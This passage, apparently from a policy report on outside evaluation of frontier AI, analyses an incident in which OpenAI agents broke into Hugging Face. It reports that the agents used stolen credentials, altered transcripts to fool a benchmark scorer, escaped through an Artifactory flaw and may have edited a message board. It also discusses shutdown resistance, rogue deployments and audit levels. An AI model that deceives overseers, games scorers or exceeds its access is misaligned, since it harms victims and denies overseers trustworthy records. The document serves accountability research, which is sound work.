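As a second test, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the clock. The other ten actions fell between known times, and the investigators' estimates for these were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but finding no large errors in ten estimates is still compatible with large errors in up to 28 percent of all such estimates.

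The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that activity rose sharply on 11 July. They are less reliable for showing which agent was first when two made the same discovery within minutes of each other. In one case, the analysis dated an agent's tampering to before the board existed, which Wijk and colleagues think is a mistake, possibly in the estimated time.

### Deleted and altered records

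OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. The greater worry was that the agents might have changed records, since they had the skill and a reason to do so.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack. By then, agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators searched the agents' transcripts for attempts to do this and found some, but saw none succeed. But they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, when deletion would have been easiest. They consider significant changes to the board unlikely but can't rule them out.

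On 13 July, 19 agents published keys for signing messages cryptographically, which makes later edits to the signed messages detectable. They had signed only 429 messages by the end of that day, so the signatures help very little in checking the rest for edits.

The investigators also found falsified tool-call records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every case they found was small and easy to spot. When agents gave a reason for their interest in altering transcripts, it was to fool the benchmark's scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators found no evidence that agents had falsified their chains of thought.

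The investigators' first search for deception missed all the false entries, and they learned of them only on the third visit. They can't rule out subtler falsification, because a good forgery would look like an ordinary entry. They argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries, the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate cases. That argument is reasonable, but a comparison with logs the agents couldn't access would be better evidence.

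### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. So the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on this public OpenAI model.

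These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of their work was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators eventually caught these errors but expect that they missed others.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. An analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

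This has less effect on the count of agents that joined the attack, which depends mostly on recognising conspicuous actions. The investigators also report that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, but a reader that excuses deception would produce the same finding. They acknowledge that their scans could have missed stronger examples and are not confident they would have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

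Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs, but commercial models refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it ran on its own machines. OpenAI's safeguards also blocked the METR and Redwood team until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. Using different models helps when comparing the two investigations, because GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less likely to make exactly the same mistakes.

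### Who should set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It could also redact any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private draft contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the rest are paraphrased or missing.

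The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. This arrangement is clever because readers learn whether the company suppressed something important, even when they can't learn what it was. They still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

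Some critics think the restrictions went too far. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems, like AI developers, have intellectual property to protect, yet outsiders can get access to those systems.

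Air-crash investigations show how a company can assist an investigation without controlling it. After a crash in the United States, the manufacturer's engineers usually help, but the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine, can demand records, and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to publish its findings. In the Hugging Face case, the company under investigation chose the dates, approved the questions, supplied the evidence and edited out what it considered confidential.

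METR had asked for more in a proposal published on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. It called on companies to log all incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

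OpenAI's terms met part of the proposal. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones in it, and the investigators read unredacted reasoning from more than a thousand runs. But they did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigators also could not run the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators could read the agents' reasons, but they could not test them on that model through reruns with altered evidence, like those Anthropic performed on its PyPI incident.

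METR and Redwood defend the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and repeatedly supplied more data. They call it an excellent precedent. OpenAI could have refused, so the alternative in July 2026 may well have been no outside investigation at all. That is a good reason for METR to have accepted the terms, but it doesn't give governments or the public a good reason to regard them as sufficient.

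The limit on dates seems more damaging than the redactions. Readers of the report know roughly what kinds of detail OpenAI removed. But nobody outside the company has checked the earlier episodes in training or the later compromise of its systems to the same standard, so readers have no comparable way to judge what those records contain.

### Where separately held records agree

Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), which quotes from the reconstruction. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures of 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

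A third record comes from a security firm that was monitoring public repositories at the time. Its SC Media article, *Dead drops in public*, describes two Hugging Face repositories that the agents used to store files. The firm's systems catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times run from shortly after 17:00 UTC on 11 July to about 01:40 the next morning. The record covers only about 8 percent of the campaign, but neither OpenAI nor the agents could alter the firm's copies.

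| Claim | OpenAI's records, as METR and Redwood read them | Records held by others |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in happened | Transcripts and board messages show agents carrying it out | Hugging Face detected it and announced it before OpenAI came forward |
| It peaked on 11 July | Traffic on the board was highest that day | Hugging Face's daily count was highest that day, and the security firm's files date from that evening and night |
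| It ended on 13 July | Agents lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face reports cutting off access |
| Agents shared files through Hugging Face | Transcripts mention it | The security firm has copies of files from two repositories |
| About 700 agents took part | AI agents counted them from transcripts | No separate count |
| Two OpenAI models were responsible | Transcripts identify them | No separate identification |

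The agreement on dates is stronger evidence because Hugging Face gave a rough date before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have fitted its account to OpenAI's. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, the company wrote that the attacker had moved through its internal systems "over a weekend", and the 11th and 12th were a Saturday and Sunday.

The later timeline is less independent. By the time Hugging Face published it, the two companies were working together, and it includes details about OpenAI's evaluation that must have come from OpenAI. SC Media reports that some of the 17,600 actions came from logs that Hugging Face recovered from an outside computing service the agents had taken over. Those logs are probably the source of the 3,779 actions on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face itself. Because the agents had controlled that service, its logs are less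 trustworthy than logs from machines they never reached.

Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its own records. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI's disclosure supplied the attacker's identity. Hugging Face saw commands arriving from many short-lived computing environments, but it could not tell from those commands which model wrote them or how many separate agents were involved. On both points, the public depends on OpenAI's records and on three outsiders who read them.

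OpenAI's report is weaker confirmation of METR's agent counts than an independent investigation would be. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, credits the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents to both reports. But METR and Redwood got their transcripts from OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. If the transcripts were wrong about the number of agents, both reports would probably be wrong in the same way. METR and Redwood also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they can't vouch for the rest of it.

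The records led to different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports supporting evidence from the company, which says the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

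An agent with either motive might have opened the same files, so the logs don't show which motive it had. The second explanation seems more likely, because many agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible and so would probably not have expected to find a solution to steal. This conclusion still rests on what the agents wrote, and AI agents did most of the reading.

### Why auditors ask the bank

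Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company shows them its own accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its evidence standard, AS 1105, information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than information only from inside it.

Comparing the developer's records with the victim's can reveal honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. A bank and its customer keep separate records of the same account, using different staff and software. An error in one is unlikely to appear in the other, so if the two balances match, both are probably right. Two reports prepared from the same ledger would match even if the ledger were wrong.

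ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmation, mostly covers how to request it. The auditor decides what to confirm and whom to ask, sends the request and receives the answer directly. If the company being audited handled the letters, it could choose a friendly respondent or change the reply. If a requested answer doesn't come, the auditor has to look for other evidence.

By this standard, the confirmation from Hugging Face is good but informal. An investigator following the auditors' procedure would write to the victim separately, ask for its log entries at particular times without revealing what the transcripts contained, and then compare the entries with the transcripts. Doing this before the developer and the victim exchanged records would also be sensible, though in this case the investigator would have had only a few days.

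Auditors also know that outside confirmation is incomplete. A bank can confirm a company's account with it, but not whether the company owes money to another bank. Similarly, Hugging Face can confirm the attack on its own systems, but not whether the agents attacked anyone else.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. According to OpenAI, the agents only read data in two of the accounts. The owners could check this, but OpenAI did not name the services publicly. Reuters reported that one of the compromised parties was a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

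Release notes from JFrog, which makes Artifactory, support part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI said that its agents had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the product. JFrog's notes for a new version describe several weaknesses that an attacker could combine into a serious attack. They confirm that such weaknesses existed, but only OpenAI's records can show that the agents used them.

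### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic found three break-ins at real organisations by searching its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs. The search was not prompted by a victim's alarm. Each organisation could confirm or dispute the break-in from its own logs. PyPI should also have a record of the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded, since it hosted and removed it.

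None of these parties could confirm the total, because it depended on Anthropic's search being complete. The fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, so involving an outside reviewer helped expose the gap in that search before METR had read the missing transcripts.

The total number of runs is also a poor basis for an incident rate, because a model in a properly sealed sandbox can't break into a real organisation. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. An outside reviewer should ask how many of those runs had a working internet connection and calculate the rate from that number instead.

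In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report about one of its cyber tests, in which agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. The institute was both the evaluator and the party whose containment had failed. It doesn't sell the model, so it has little reason to make the model look safe, but it could be tempted to blame the model for weaknesses in the test environment. It later searched stored transcripts, which was useful, but it was checking its own archive.

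The people the agents targeted could confirm what reached them. If Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was involved, ran the model on its own servers and logged its inputs and outputs, it might also be able to compare those logs with the institute's transcripts. Neither source would show whether the test environment had misled the agents about what was real, so an outsider would need to inspect the environment.

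The institute's case lends some support to one finding from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Because this has happened in tests run by separate organisations on models from different developers, a peculiarity of OpenAI's set-up is less likely to explain it. How often agents do this is unknown, because investigators looked closely at these runs only after something had gone wrong.

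## Outside evaluators: independence, access and legal duties

OpenAI largely set the terms on which outsiders studied the Hugging Face attack. Routine evaluations raise the same problem before anything has gone wrong. A developer invites an organisation to test a model, check a method or examine its safety practices, and then cites the result as outside support. The strength of that support depends on how independent the evaluator is and how much it can see.

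### Money, questions, publication and data

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to its web page *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably pay for much of that use itself. It could not buy early access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can grant. When an evaluator does charge, payment is less of a problem if it doesn't depend on the result, as in Concordia's contract with DeepSeek.

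The choice of questions matters as much as the funding, because a correct answer to a badly chosen question can still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those the company selected. In a shutdown test, the evaluator could then decide whether to put the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, a choice that made a large difference to Palisade's results.

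A developer may control what is published through a right to approve the report, remove confidential details, or withdraw from the exercise without public disclosure. The right to withdraw can work much like a veto, while removing a detail such as a password does little harm.

Finally, if the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions and train later models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests and the auditor can't leak the developer's secrets. The evaluator also needs to keep the transcripts, or at least have a right to return to them, so that it can rescore the runs if someone finds a fault in the grader.

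### What the evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs before release, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version that doesn't refuse, and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, tools and permissions, broad topics in the training data, safety measures, and the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
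| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data, sampling settings, and the probability of each output token | Tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal activity and full access to its filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, and the make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

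In a shutdown test, an evaluator with AL1 access can establish that a model sabotages the shutdown script and estimate how often it does so under stated settings. Palisade did this with less access. AL1 would also have given Palisade the chain of thought of OpenAI's models, and it would let an evaluator run the test before release.

AL2 can make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model has to choose between the single words "stop" and "continue", an evaluator can read the probability of each word directly. One query would reveal a 0.1 percent chance of "continue", whereas ruling out a rate that high by sampling takes about 3,000 runs without a "continue". The gain is much smaller in a test like Palisade's, where the model can sabotage shutdown in many ways, each taking several steps. Fine-tuning can also draw out behaviour that prompting alone misses, but the result shows what someone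 could make the model do, which may differ greatly from what the released version tends to do.

AL3 helps evaluators more with judging a model's motive and whether a result would hold outside the test. They can look in the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, even when it writes nothing suspicious. The evidence for these methods comes from openly available models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Charnock's team thought developers could clearly provide AL2.

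Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That is long enough to run tests they have already built, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one tested.

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. None of them includes the tools a company would use to stop its own agents, or its records of having stopped them. An evaluator checking a company's claim that it can shut down a system would need both, and would have to examine the company as well as the model.

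### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit of a company justifies. The AL scale describes only what an evaluator gets to see.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with chain of thought, and the company's written statements, over a few weeks or months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
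| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff interviews, over months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, and the right to examine any decision, over years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion between several parties |
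| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated, and unknown flaws in the cryptography |

Suppose a company claims that its agents always allow a shutdown. An AAL-1 auditor could run a shutdown test on one agent but would largely take the company's word that customers use the same version. An AAL-2 auditor could verify the version, rerun a sample of the company's own shutdown tests and ask staff what happened when they last had to stop an agent. An AAL-3 auditor could watch real shutdowns for years, which would provide the first direct evidence of how the agents behave outside a test. An AAL-4 audit would support the claim even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

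Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can be correct for what it examined but not for the company as a whole. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which could affect a shutdown claim. The public chatbot may allow every shutdown while an internal research agent with wider permissions doesn't. The company may give an agent a new tool a week after the audit. A model that stops when asked may belong to a larger system that automatically restarts it. And a thief who steals the model's weights can run it on a computer that the company can't switch off.

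They consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend it as the minimum for the most capable AI systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and in January 2026 they expected it to become feasible by mid-2026.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on tools and institutions that don't yet exist in usable form. To rule out hidden training runs, an auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure environments that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small, non-production systems. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors working for years, paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement and hardware that can prove what it ran.

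Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain, and the dates look optimistic given how much of the list is still at the research stage. Several of the paper's contributors also work for METR or Apollo, which might carry out such audits. That is relevant to the paper's case for more auditing, but it doesn't undermine the levels themselves.

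### Running a test, reviewing one and auditing a company

Companies and journalists often use "independent evaluation" for three different jobs. An evaluator may run its own tests to produce new evidence about a model, review the developer's tests to see whether the method could support the conclusion, or audit the organisation to see whether people followed a rule.

METR ran its own tests for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March.

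METR assessed whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. This matters for shutdown because people can't switch off agents they don't know about. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

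METR used the word "plausibly" and did not claim that such a deployment had happened or estimate how likely one was. The reassuring part of the conclusion is firmer but became outdated sooner, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The spring report is therefore weak evidence about the models companies were using by December.

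METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval in some earlier work, but this time no company could block the public report. Participants saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Companies could still remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR promised to tell readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, much as in the Hugging Face inquiry. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

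Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. For example, if ten companies joined, three had serious problems and two of those three left, the published report would find serious problems at one of eight companies, or 12.5 percent, when the true share was 30 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but under its terms readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

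METR also describes how its need for good relations with companies affected the report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as any careful author might have done. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a loss for customers and regulators, who would want to know whose controls were weakest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". According to the report, the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Both statements could well be true, since there have been few comparable assessments.

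The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is an example of the second job. OpenAI ran the experiments on the model's dangerous capabilities and asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations, along with OpenAI's follow-up. A reviewer can point out that a test would miss the danger it is meant to find, perhaps early enough for the developer to fix the test. But the developer still runs the test and records the results.

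METR has done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports, most recently in October and November 2026, when it reviewed two sections of the August report. A reviewer could notice, without running a shutdown test, that its success rule ignores failed attempts at sabotage, but would need the transcripts to discover that someone had miscounted the runs.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed a law or its own published policy. If the policy requires a shutdown test before every release, the auditor looks for a dated result, the name of whoever approved the release and a record of any exceptions. A company can fail the audit for running the test a day late, however good the test is, and passing doesn't show that the test is useful.

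In an example AAL-2 finding from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor does two of these jobs, reproducing the company's internal capability tests and confirming that staff followed the rule for releasing the model. For a shutdown claim, doing both would be much more useful than doing either alone.

### What reporting standards leave out

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluations in May 2026. It asks evaluators to state:

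- the claim, such as that one system outperforms another or that a safeguard withstands attack
- the content of the tasks
- the system they tested, including its tools, safeguards and reasoning setting
- the budget in attempts, tokens, time and money
- how they tried to draw out the behaviour
- how they checked for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and evaluation awareness, and how confirmed cases affected the score.

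If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call the result a lower bound. All of this is sensible, although evaluators can omit details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI also asks people who test its products to run at least a baseline through Codex, its programming agent, because many people will use the model there. That seems reasonable as long as evaluators can also use other harnesses.

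The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, mostly covers what developers owe evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the property being tested. It recommends that evaluators receive the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. An evaluator with too little access could still satisfy OpenAI's guidance by describing its test carefully, which AEF-1 is meant to prevent.

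Neither document provides a standard for shutdown claims, and the international network's best-practice guidance formally excludes red-team tests. OpenAI did not address such claims. It said that a harness built for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for.

The rules for capability tests don't fully suit shutdown tests. Evaluators measuring capability should use the setup that draws out a model's best performance, but the setup that most provokes shutdown resistance gives only a worst case. Estimating how often a model typically resists requires prompts and tasks like those in ordinary use. A report on shutdown should give both the worst case and the typical rate, and label them clearly.

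The experiments by Palisade, Google DeepMind and others suggest what such a report should contain besides the prompts and the scoring rule:

- what the model stood to lose by stopping, such as unfinished work
- results from comparison runs with no shutdown, or with nothing at stake
- the share of runs in which the model suspected a test
- any differences between the shutdown mechanism in the test and the one the company really uses.

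### Duties and promises as of December 2026

Outside evaluation of frontier AI is still mostly voluntary. The main US laws have passed, but their auditing provisions have not yet taken effect.

| Measure | Status | Provision on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published in 2025, applies to companies that sign it | Outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time |
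| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | The state must set criteria for designated auditors by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers from 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Companies agree to use an external auditor |
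| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Made in September 2026, voluntary | Outside evaluators will work inside the companies |

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations but doesn't specify what access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL1 is the minimum. They infer this partly from other parts of the Code, and they concede that it leaves room for disagreement. A developer could therefore sign the Code and still argue with an evaluator about whether it must reveal its system prompt.

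Illinois goes further than the other American states. Its audit duty applies to frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone may not be much of a deterrent.

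The Illinois audit assesses compliance with the law, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and developers must publish a redacted report. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for how long records are kept, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, risks from their internal use of models. An auditor would probably examine a shutdown test only if that framework promised one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer hires the auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

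The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls California's SB 813 the nation's first framework for independent assessments. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require developers to undergo one. It requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. An audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which may lead some developers to commission one.

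AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they will have to sign and date a statement that each audit followed the law, and they can't have financial or other interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek a job with the company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards. The official summary of the final law doesn't include that period, so an auditor may be able to join the company as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods to prevent this.

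The voluntary promises are broader but easier to abandon. President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but nobody can enforce it in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. METR lists one relevant exercise since then. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research reported on three weeks spent testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. By March, long before the pledges, a METR staff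 member had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic. These visits show that the arrangement is practical, but they fall short of a permanent presence with a right to ask about anything.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that voluntary evaluation has a structural limit: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's account of its compromises supports this. But METR has still published criticism, such as its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That is good evidence that METR can disagree with a developer, but it doesn't show how often METR chose not to.

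A legal duty to hire an auditor would make it harder for a company to walk away from an audit, but the company could still choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a body that oversees the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of company accounts. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. This would particularly help with shutdown claims, because a company that withheld its failed runs could no longer expect a clean report.

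Developers also worry that evaluators will leak secrets, and a recent breach at METR shows that this is a serious concern. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that silently disabled its login. An attacker got an agent to reveal a key to a developer's public models and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) valued the stolen usage at about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily and produce many odd errors, and it had no spending limit on the key.

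METR learned of a second weakness in May from an independent researcher. A public tool for viewing transcripts could have exposed unpublished data, including some private models' output that METR had accidentally put in the database. Attackers had probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

A month before the theft, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) had described strict controls, such as letting researchers view transcripts only from models they had permission to access. But the researcher's server was outside METR's infrastructure. An AAL-2 audit is supposed to find this kind of gap between policy and practice in a developer, and evaluators evidently need similar checks. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts where possible.

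These incidents are a good reason to control evaluators' access, but a weaker reason to refuse it. Developers have leaks too, and Brundage and colleagues cite at least two developers that have lost research secrets to theft. An evaluator can do most AL1 and AL2 work through an interface, without the model's weights leaving the developer's servers.

Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. Even $5 million is only 1 percent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, while the cheapest audit would take 6 percent of revenue from a start-up that earns $5 million. In *AB 1405*, a 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly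 notes that audits are costly and the industry is still developing. Staff time may matter more than fees, because the people who can explain a model to an evaluator are usually busy preparing its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage the evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

A harder problem, especially for shutdown claims, is that the science is still immature. Researchers still disagree about what the existing tests measure, so an auditor could certify that a company ran its shutdown test correctly without knowing whether the test predicts anything about a real shutdown. The certificate might then give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise".

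Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on better science, so waiting for it would be a mistake. An auditor can already check that the company tested the model it released, counted every run and disclosed the bad ones. The auditor can also state in the report how little the test establishes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding expire when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, a finding that a model allows shutdown would lapse as soon as the developer rewrote the system prompt, and someone would have to run the test again.

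## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a test was run as reported

Auditors mostly rely on records that the company could have edited. An outsider may want stronger evidence that a named model produced the reported outputs on a named test. Rerunning the test would provide that evidence, but developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Evaluators also keep some test items secret because they are hazardous or a developer might train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

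Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the ideal as "double-blindness", in which the evaluator can't directly access the model's parameters and the developer can't learn exactly which tests the evaluator runs. The highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would need tools that provide this.

### Publishing a fingerprint first

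The cheapest tool is a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. To commit to a set of test items, an evaluator can:

1. add a long random number to the file and compute a hash of the two together
2. publish the hash
3. reveal the file and the random number after the test, so that anyone can recompute the hash.

Without the random number, someone who saw the hash of a result such as "7 of 100" could hash all 101 possible results and find the match.

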